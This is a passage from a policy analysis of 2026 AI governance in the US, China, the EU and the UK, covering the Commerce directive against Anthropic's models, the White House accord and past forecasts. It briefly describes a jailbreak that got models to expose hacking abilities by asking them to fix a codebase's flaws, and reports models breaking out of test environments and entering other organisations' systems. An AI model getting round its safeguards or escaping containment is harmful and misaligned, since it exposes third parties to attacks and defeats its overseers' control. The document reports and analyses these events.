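Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported abilities gave a factual basis for the possible danger from foreign intelligence services, but they found the legal reasoning novel. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had told companies that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought BIS had none. The government had also never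 before used a rule about military intelligence in a few countries to support a ban on all foreigners. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

The department was also inconsistent. In June 2026 it still let Chinese companies rent American chips over the internet, yet it told Anthropic that letting a Canadian use a model over the internet was an export.

### Reasons for the directive

Commerce never published its reasons. News reports traced the letter to an American company's warning to senior officials that researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and reach its full hacking abilities. Unnamed officials suggested that the company was Amazon.

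In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that it had received only spoken evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round safeguards. The technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In a demonstration Anthropic watched, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It added that if the government recalled every model open to this kind of jailbreak, developers could release almost nothing.

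Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and Commerce may have had intelligence that it could not reveal. But Anthropic did want Congress to let officials block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical evidence. Government testers had also helped probe Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, so officials had a chance to object before hundreds of millions of people could use the model.

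### The withdrawal, and GPT-5.6

On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards but stayed offline, presumably because anyone could sign up for it.

The same day, OpenAI held back the full launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it first gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

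Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, the same day the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Lutnick cited three commitments by Anthropic as the basis for the decision: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

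BIS had also revised its estimate of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Neither that estimate nor Anthropic's promises show that the models were too dangerous on 12 June but safe by 30 June. Commerce clearly gained leverage. Trump had made cooperation before release voluntary, and within a month one developer had promised to cooperate to get its products back and another had delayed a launch because officials asked.

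### "Vibe policymaking" and the case for testing

John Bailey, writing for the think tank AEI, called these weeks "vibe policymaking" in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026). He used the phrase to mean case-by-case deals with no clear standard, public explanation or predictable process. His best evidence is that weaker models, available to the public since October 2025, had the same vulnerability. He argued that without a way to measure risk, officials could not tell a new danger from an old one in a more powerful model.

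Bailey wanted developers to give the government regular access to their models before release. He proposed scoring risks much the way security experts score software flaws, and linking each score to a predetermined response. He also wanted a better-funded CAISI with direct ties to the national security agencies.

Six weeks earlier, Londono had also accused the administration of having no policy, but he thought it was regulating too much, whereas Bailey thought it was regulating badly. Both would have relied more on CAISI. Their agreement that the administration had no policy carries some weight because they disagreed about the remedy.

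Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) took the opposing view in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, arguing in May that testing models is part of beating rivals rather than an alternative to it. They reasoned that armies and businesses will not rely on systems they cannot trust, that public distrust was already stalling infrastructure projects, and that developers need to understand how a model works to improve it. They concluded that the country that best understands frontier models will probably be best placed to use them widely.

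This argument explains why CAISI and the June order both treat testing as a service to American industry. But it can be tested only if some government actions would count against it. A government that tested models for the sake of dominance would pay for enough testers, act before release when it could, and treat equally dangerous models alike.

The record is poor on all three. Frazier and Rozenshtein themselves noted that CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, had lost about a third of its staff, roughly 1,000 people, to budget cuts. They put public spending on non-defence AI research at about a tenth of the $32 billion a year that a national commission had recommended. Commerce recalled Fable 5 after its launch but did not recall GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could do the same things. The request to OpenAI fits the prediction better, because officials made it before GPT-5.6's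 public release.

The directive fits neither version of the race reading well. A government seeking market share would not cut off every foreign customer overnight, and some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason to build their own systems. The denial version would explain a ban on users in China but not in Canada, and the same department had just approved hundreds of thousands of AI chips for Chinese companies.

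### The September accord and the December deadlines

Over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed cases in which their models had broken out of test environments or entered other organisations' systems. On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The White House announced dates for these layers on 3 December.

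| Layer of control | What the companies accepted in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Watch what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and keep them from hacking | Plan and timetable by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
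| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive the reports and oversee repairs | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The signatories said it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the signatories have no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet every date in the table before any outside audit is complete.

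On 4 October, Trump assigned the follow-up to a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and is due to report within 120 days on the technology's risks and opportunities. Its charter, quoted in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026), contains a request for plans against AI-enabled threats and a warning against "overregulation".

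In September, Amodei proposed that developers slow down together so that they could evaluate new models properly, and Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea. Clayton rejected it in a television interview, saying that no American should think it a good strategy. According to Riley, Clayton also told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high".

Unlike in the fight over state laws, the race argument here conflicted with what large AI companies wanted. The heads of three leading developers asked for more time, and Clayton turned them down. The refusal is better evidence for the race reading than most of what officials have said about China, but it is still only a statement, and the administration gave up little by making it. Nvidia, which sells chips to all three developers, also had reason to dislike a slowdown.

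### Whether a procedure emerged

Between June and December, the government moved from an emergency order towards regular arrangements. This is consistent with Lindblom, who would not have expected officials to begin with a finished system. Bailey asked who decides, on what evidence, with what notice and with what recourse, and those questions are a fair test of how far the government got.

| Question | Directive of 12 June | Arrangements by early December |
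|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Commerce Secretary | The NSA decides which models are covered; Commerce can still restore its controls on Anthropic |
| On what evidence? | Reports of a jailbreak that Commerce never made public | Classified tests of hacking ability; later, auditors' findings |
| With what notice? | None | Up to 30 days of government access before trusted partners get the model, if the developer volunteers |
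| With what recourse? | A lawsuit or a private negotiation | No public appeal process |

The government improved most at giving advance notice. Restricting GPT-5.6 before its public launch did far less damage than recalling Fable 5, and OpenAI's staged release resembled what Trump had described in the June order. The government had evidently learned from the recall, or at least from the complaints about it.

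The rest is hard to judge because the government kept it secret. In September a group of organisations asked Trump to publish the review framework his agencies had designed under the June order. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. Officials can improve a secret procedure by trial and error, but developers cannot plan for a standard they have not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it evenly.

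The accord also builds less on the June framework than the timing suggests. The framework lets the government examine a model's hacking ability before release, whereas under the accord companies hire their own auditors to check their own controls. The accord's public terms do not specify what officials would do if an auditor reported a failure, and the June framework did not specify a response to findings either.

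By December the government had a routine for talking to developers, which it had lacked in the spring, but it still had no settled procedure for restricting a model. Lindblom's account allows for slow progress of this kind. It would be hard to defend if the next alarming report led to another letter like the one of 12 June.

### The four tests

No single goal took priority throughout the year. The Pentagon put control over its suppliers ahead of access to a leading model. For eighteen days Commerce put preventing misuse ahead of sales, speed and relations with allies, then reversed those priorities. From late September the White House put speed first, with safety measures that the companies would carry out themselves. The race reading explains policy best in the autumn and poorly in the winter and spring.

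*The triggers were mostly domestic.* A contract dispute led to the designation. New hacking abilities in American models prompted the June order, and a warning from an American company reportedly led to the directive. A run of accidents at American laboratories came before the accord. China appeared in the directive's legal grounds as a possible user of stolen abilities, but no decision followed news that Chinese developers were catching up.

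The directive was about as large a step as Commerce could take against a single product, and Commerce issued it without first trying it on a smaller scale. Officials then withdrew it before they had explained what it was for, as the directionless version of muddling through predicts. The changes since July have been small, voluntary and easy to revise, which is much closer to what Lindblom described.

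The agencies coordinated worst in June. Trump had given the new system to the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security, with Commerce only consulting, but ten days later Commerce acted on its own authority. The task force put several of the competing officials in one group but did not end the contradictions. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He insisted that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk after a federal judge had ruled otherwise, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On 3 December he attended the meeting at which the government and Anthropic agreed on dates for keeping the company's models safe.

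## China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

When Jay Clayton rejected a joint slowdown, he assumed that someone else would overtake American developers if they paused. Only China is in a position to do that, so its government's aims matter. The European Union (EU) and the United Kingdom are useful for comparison because neither has a realistic chance of first place. If they made the same choices as Washington, a race for first place may not explain those choices.

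### Adoption and self-reliance in China

China's main AI policy is AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets of more than 70% take-up of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, described the next stage. He wanted practical use to lead innovation, beginning with dirty or dangerous work such as mining and disaster rescue, according to *Planning Agency Sets Out Response to AI's Effects on Employment* (Zhu Yanran, 2026).

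The AI Plus plan does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or outperform people at most mental tasks. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes this omission and reports that China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 commits only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also not pooled the country's computing power, as a state AGI project would probably require.

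The government's other aim is to stop depending on foreign technology. At the same press conference, one of Wang's colleagues promised "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in key technologies, and help finding the first buyers for new domestic products (Zhou Yifei, *How to Respond to the Risk of AI Replacing Jobs?*, 2026). Beijing had already discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200, giving up computing power to protect Huawei. That decision makes sense in a contest that lasts decades, but a government trying to reach AGI before the United States would more likely have bought every chip it could get.

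China also regulates AI more than the American race argument implies. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and many must register their services with the internet regulator. The State Council began work on a general AI law in 2023, but the country still had none in November 2026, according to Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026).

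Wang promised to speed up that law and to set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. He also offered companies transition periods, lower compliance costs and "sandboxes" for testing products under supervision. Officials would review the rules regularly and change those that no longer fit. This way of regulating resembles the "muddling through" that Lindblom described.

Abroad, the Chinese government presents itself as a sponsor of shared rules. In July 2026, Xi Jinping compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Xinhua's *The Dialectics of AI Development and Governance* (2026) reports that China had just launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and that Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Chinese officials also say they have led the development of 78 international AI standards (Xinhua, *China leads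 development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026).

These offers are diplomacy, but they also prepare customers for Chinese technology, much as the American AI Exports Program does for American technology. China therefore competes in the race for market share, whatever its plans for AGI.

### Frontier ambitions and the *Qiushi* essay

The evidence that China is racing for the most advanced AI comes mainly from its companies. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked fourth among 189 models. Zhou Li's essay *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026) cites this and two other Chinese releases as signs of an escalating "model race" and a narrowing gap with the United States. All three companies published their models' weights and charge a fraction of what American companies charge for comparable closed models.

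Some Chinese AI executives have more ambitious goals. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) writes that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist talks openly about AI that improves itself. jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

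Companies can race without a government plan, as American ones do, but the Chinese state has more control over its companies and its own reasons for caution. Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. A party with that priority has little reason to want a system that nobody can control.

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, which took this danger seriously. Qing Yuan (2026) warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language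 on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

Qing Yuan's proposals were much milder than the warning. They included firm safety limits and research on tools for detecting risks, but also room for industry to experiment. International cooperation would begin with uncontroversial subjects such as weather warnings and disaster relief. Qing Yuan attacked unilateral export controls and did not call for anyone to slow down.

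Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days later, so the essay may have been partly for foreign readers. But *Qiushi*'s website republished the part containing the warning on 27 November, after the summit, as *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026). Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks before the essay appeared, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

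On this evidence, the Chinese state mainly wants AI adoption and independence from foreign suppliers, while several Chinese companies want AGI. There is no publicly known state project to reach AGI first. Such a project could be secret, but it would need chips and electricity on a scale that is hard to hide.

### Ó hÉigeartaigh's "most dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, has criticised talk of a race since at least 2018. That year, he and Cave warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that the rhetoric alone could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. His later chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction" concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung,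 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

His case has two parts. One is about China's aims. In The Wire China in 2025, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and that its leaders had not made AGI a national priority. Ó hÉigeartaigh's title, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, sums up their view.

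The other part is about who gains from the story. Transformer traces its use in lobbying back to 2017, when Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. One official later decided the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. When the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times. Transformer's article draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't independent support for his argument, but the lobbying is on the public record.

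The lobbyists' claims had some basis. American alarm began in 2017 because China's State Council had just published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and others had reason to take that goal seriously.

A harder objection is that China may be concentrating on adoption partly because American export controls left it little choice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories would be unwise to bet everything on computing power because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If the controls explain China's restraint, that restraint would be evidence that they work, and China might start racing if Washington relaxed them.

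China could also reach AGI without aiming for it, because a country that keeps improving its models for factories and programmers may end up with much the same systems as one that set out to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh himself granting that AI might at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. Anyone who accepts that possibility has to care about what China can do as well as what it intends.

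Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that China had no state-led race to AGI in 2025, and the evidence from 2026 weakens that claim only a little. He is less persuasive if by "fiction" he means that there is no serious rivalry. Graylin takes a more defensible position in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepting that the competition is real but calling the usual story about AGI incomplete.

### Racing against a country that may not be racing

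None of this establishes why the US government acts as it does, because the consequences of misjudging a rival can matter more than the likelihood of misjudging it.

Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for a set of beliefs that makes racing look necessary. Under this doctrine, AI first learns to do AI research, so whoever is ahead improves faster and the gap grows. The leader then uses its advantage to build new weapons and defences. Finally, it can disable its rivals with little loss to itself. If all three claims are true, a lead of a few months could be decisive.

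Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official rates losing such a race as a harm of 100 and the expense of racing as 4. If racing would prevent the loss whenever China was racing, it would be worthwhile once the chance of a Chinese race passed 4%. If haste also brought a 5% chance of losing control of AI, another harm of 100, the total downside of racing would be 9 and the threshold would rise to 9%. An official who was 90% sure that China was not racing would still choose to race, though only narrowly.

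The calculation leaves out China's reaction. Rendall and colleagues argue that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative becomes widely accepted. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of America's AI Action Plan had made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. A critique in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, adds that rivals quickly copy advances in AI, so racing ahead can speed up their progress. Both effects make racing less valuable, because the American effort partly creates or helps the competitor it is meant to beat.

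The race reading can therefore be true of Washington even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about Beijing. But officials who believed in the dominance doctrine would not have licensed H200 chips for China, and Rendall and colleagues cite those sales as evidence that the United States has not raced consistently. At least one of Trump's AI advisers, Sriram Krishnan, rejected the doctrine's premise, calling imminent AGI "a distraction". Any race the administration was running was mostly not the race for dominance that would justify such desperate calculations.

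### Why the EU delayed its AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the broadest AI law that any large economy has passed. It bans a few uses and regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for loans. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026.

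In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, refused within days but proposed a delay in November. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules to December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and toys.

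The Commission's main reason was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, and some member states had been slow to appoint regulators. It also wanted to cut paperwork for European businesses. A 2024 report by the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had described this paperwork as a drag on growth. Trump's officials had also been attacking European technology rules, but the Commission denied giving way to them.

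The EU delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which gave relief to the many European companies that make or use them. The Commission kept the duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025 and fall mostly on American companies. The strictest of these duties apply from 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's reporting order. A government worried about losing a race at the frontier would have relaxed the duties on general-purpose models first.

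The EU also sought investment. On 13 November 2026, when EU leaders met in Dublin for their first in-depth discussion of AI, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe planned seven "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion. She put the cost of Europe's wider goal of technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more. She wanted Europe to depend less on foreign suppliers, including American ones. The gigafactory budget is less than a tenth of the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced for Stargate, their American data-centre project.

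### Britain's missing AI bill

Britain has put off writing an AI law. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government decided to rely on existing regulators and said it would not rush to legislate. It founded the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models and held an international summit at Bletchley Park, to which it invited China.

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise that July, but no bill followed. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to align with the Trump administration. That month Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. By June ministers were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which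 delayed the legislation again.

Investment pledges came faster. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain. But in April 2026 OpenAI paused a large computing project in north-east England. Zhou Li attributes the pause to industrial electricity at about four times the American price and waits of three to eight years for a grid connection, and adds that OpenAI also wanted suitable regulatory conditions. Postponing the AI bill could not lower electricity prices or shorten the wait for a grid connection.

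On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In his office's statement, "We need to draw a line in the sand", he warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. In September a parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's "Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation" (December 2026).

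There is a case for that order, since British law has limited power over models that companies build in California. The order also lets the government warn about losing control of AI without yet imposing requirements on the companies it hopes will invest.

### Whether fear of falling behind is a race motive

The European Union and the United Kingdom postponed AI rules and competed for data centres, though neither had any prospect of leading the world in AI. The same behaviour in the United States can therefore be explained without an ambition to beat China. In all of these places, companies dislike compliance costs and politicians like to announce investment.

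A defender of the race reading can answer that the Europeans were racing too. In his report, Draghi worried at length about Europe falling behind the United States and China. On this view, all three governments loosened their rules out of the same fear, so the comparison supports the race reading.

If any worry about competitiveness counts as a race motive, the race reading predicts deregulation in every country that has or hopes for an AI industry, and it no longer explains anything particular to the United States. Imagining that China had no AI industry is one way to separate rivalry with China from a general fear of falling behind. The EU and the UK would still have worried about American companies, and would probably have delayed their rules much as they did. The United States would have had no serious rival to fear, but companies would still have been asking it for lighter rules.

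Another weakness of the comparison is that its cases may not count as separate evidence, because governments may have copied one another or yielded to the same pressure. Researchers who compare societies call this Galton's problem. If British ministers delayed their bill to please Trump, and Trump opposed regulation because of China, then the race helped cause the British delay. The European delay is better evidence, because missing standards would have caused trouble even without the race.

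Europe's example is also relevant to only part of American policy. It makes the race less necessary to explain light regulation and support for data centres, but it does not explain the chip controls, which Washington aimed at China and had to persuade the Netherlands to join.

### The three governments on the four tests

| Test | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which goal wins in a conflict? | Self-reliance over faster access to computing power | Lower costs for European industry over early protection from high-risk systems | Investment and good relations with Washington over a promised law |
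| What triggers a change? | Foreign controls, economic plans and new AI risks | Missing standards and complaints from companies | Shifts in Washington and new warnings about AI |
| How large is the step? | Large in industrial policy, gradual in regulation | One large law, then delays of 12 to 16 months | Small, with most commitments voluntary |
| Do agencies pull the same way? | Largely, in public; private disputes are hard to see | The Commission reversed itself, then Parliament and the member states agreed | Ministers kept delaying while a parliamentary committee asked for a bill |

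China comes closest to a consistent strategy, but its first aim is technological self-reliance. The European Union has adjusted its AI law since passing it, much as Lindblom would expect. The United Kingdom's postponements of its AI bill look more like drift, because ministers kept changing the bill's purpose without putting any version into practice.

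## Forecasts made before the decisions

A few writers took public positions on AI policy before the decisions of 2025 and 2026. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that rivalry with China would draw the US government into building advanced AI. Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors described a similar course of events in "AI 2027", a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025. That same month, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology* by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They instead expected AI to spread gradually, like earlier technologies, and opposed drastic measures.

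The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a national AI project in November 2024. The annual State of AI Report, written by investors, contained a forecast about state AI laws that its publisher later graded in *Federal vs State AI Regulation*. Much of this writing mixes predictions about what governments will do with recommendations about what they should do, and only the predictions can turn out wrong.

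| Statement | Kind | Published | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: a government AGI project | Forecast | June 2024 | End of 2028 | Not yet due |
| Aschenbrenner: key AGI secrets leak to China | Forecast | June 2024 | June 2026 | Due, but outsiders cannot check it |
| The Commission: Congress should fund a race to AGI | Advice | November 2024 | None | Not adopted |
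| "AI 2027": China begins merging its leading AI developers | Scenario | April 2025 | Mid-2026 | Missed, on public evidence |
| "AI 2027": officials help oversee the leading American developer from inside | Scenario | April 2025 | October 2027 | Not yet due |
| State of AI Report: Trump uses executive action against state AI laws | Forecast | October 2025 | October 2026 | Met in December 2025 |

### A Manhattan Project for AI

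Aschenbrenner argued that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027, that this would soon lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence would decide wars. He therefore expected that no government would leave it to start-ups. In a summary posted by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he wrote that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project".

"Some form" is loose enough that someone could count the Genesis Mission, with its Manhattan Project comparison, but Aschenbrenner had something much larger in mind. He expected the leading laboratories to join a national effort, willingly or not, Congress to spend trillions of dollars, and the core researchers to move into a secure government facility, as Dubach explains in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026). Dubach found none of this by May 2026. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a post on the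 Effective Altruism Forum, recorded growing involvement by the security agencies but no project, and marked the forecast "Open".

Aschenbrenner's predictions about the intermediate steps were less accurate. Dubach writes that Aschenbrenner expected export controls to tighten, but they loosened in 2025, and the November 2026 rule on rented chips has reversed only part of that loosening. Aschenbrenner also asked, expecting the answer no, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" Seventeen months later, the Commerce Department authorised advanced chips for G42 in Abu Dhabi.

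His technical forecasts did much better. He predicted, for example, that models would soon master a graduate-level science test on which the best model then scored about 60%, and by May 2026 one had reached 94%. This makes his political misses more informative, because if AI had stalled, the government's failure to mobilise would have told us little about its motives. AI advanced roughly as he expected, and Washington responded by selling chips to the rival he feared. That counts against a race reading in which stronger AI leads almost automatically to a national effort, though his forecast has two years left to run.

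The prediction about secrets is harder to judge. Aschenbrenner warned that the United States would "leak key AGI breakthroughs" to China's ruling party within one to two years, as quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). A successful theft may never become public. Chinese developers did stay close behind, but they also made their own advances and, according to credible allegations, trained models on the output of American models.

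The scorecard gives its one "Wrong" verdict to a related claim, that freely downloadable models would fade and leave the United States with a durable lead. By mid-2026 the best Chinese downloadable models were three to six months behind. The scorecard concludes that restricting access to American models delays China but does not deny it the technology, which weakens the case for a government project. A commenter replied that a gap of this size is still worth racing for. The commenter has a point if the last few months before superintelligence are decisive, but people disagree about whether they are.

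The Commission made recommendations but no forecast. According to MeriTalk, the first of its 32 recommendations, published on 19 November 2024, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, and the Commission wanted the Pentagon to give the work priority. In an online discussion of the proposal, *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), someone asked how often such recommendations are carried out, and the reply cited a prediction market with very little trading. Congress has not created the programme. The government had an official proposal for racing to AGI two months before Trump took office, and it chose cheaper measures.

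### The politics of "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" forecast a sequence of political events. Around the middle of 2026, Chinese leaders decide that they are falling behind and start to combine the country's AI companies and chips. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal a leading American model, and the White House ties the model's developer more closely to the security agencies. By October 2027, officials and company executives sit on a committee that oversees the work.

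By December 2026, China had shown no public sign of taking the first step. In the scenario, the US government and the country's best developer grow closer, but in March 2026 the Pentagon barred Anthropic's models. The September accord brought the two sides closer, although it left the companies to police themselves.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecast, found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace predicted. The figure depends on the averaging method. A version of the review on the forum LessWrong gives 58% to 66% when predictions are grouped by category, and a mean of 75% across individual predictions. All of these figures measure technological progress, not politics.

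The review still matters for the political dates, because in the scenario governments react to what AI can do. The Chinese step was due about 15 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would come after 23 months, in early 2027, so China would not be late yet. The oversight committee, due after 30 months, would slip to early 2029. This adjustment is fair, but it makes the scenario harder to refute, since any missing political event can be attributed to slow technology. According to FutureSearch (2026), whose forecasters worked on the original timelines, during 2025 three of the scenario's authors pushed back their dates for an AI that outperforms the best programmers, and in early 2026 two of them brought their dates forward again.

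### What the sceptics expected

Narayanan and Kapoor described what they thought was the median outcome for AI, but wrote that they "have not tried to quantify probabilities". Their chapter on policy is mostly advice. They wanted governments to reduce uncertainty about AI's risks and to build resilience, meaning many separate defences across society. They thought measures designed to control superintelligence would make things worse.

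A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, came closer to a forecast. It said policymakers can invest heavily in resilience or "be forced to take extraordinary actions". It argued that the second is more tempting because the federal government is bad at ordinary policymaking and finds it easier to justify acting against a few AI companies than changing society at large. The record of 2026 resembles this. The government's civilian cybersecurity agency lost about a third of its staff, and then the Commerce Department drove Anthropic's best models offline. But the essay gave no date, and it is not clear how much investment would have proved it wrong.

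The State of AI Report did better by being specific. It noted that the Senate's vote against the moratorium had left supporters of preemption without a bill but had not changed their minds, so it predicted that the president would act alone and the courts would have the final say. Trump signed his order two months later, and no court appears to have ruled on it since. The forecast assumed only that the president had a settled aim and that Congress would not help, so it did not depend on China.

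### Odds on the chip rules

Forecasting platforms at least attach a number to a dated question. Some, such as Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, combine volunteers' estimates, while traders on Manifold bet play money.

In December 2024, 73 forecasters answering the Metaculus question *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software* gave a 75% chance that this would happen before 2026. A few weeks later, Biden's officials included a control on model weights in the Diffusion Rule. The forecasters were right to consider controls likely, although nobody enforced this one.

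Forecasters did worse once Trump took office. An early price on Manifold's *Will Trump broadly maintain the January 2025 AI diffusion export controls?* (2025) was 66%, from only six traders, but he did not maintain the controls. By the final week, the outcome was largely public knowledge. Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025) came out on 7 May, six days before the announcement, and on 8 May the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) offered advice on a replacement.

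RAND's crowd expected that replacement to come quickly. The question in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) was whether broad new controls on chips, cloud access or model weights would take effect between 1 May and 31 December 2025. Changes shown in two snapshots of the Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) imply a crowd forecast of about 55% on 9 May, four days before Commerce dropped the old rule, and about 56% at the end of July. The forecast had fallen to 5% by the close, and no such controls appeared that year. The forecasters had believed officials who said they were working on a new scheme. The officials were working on one, but it took them until November 2026.

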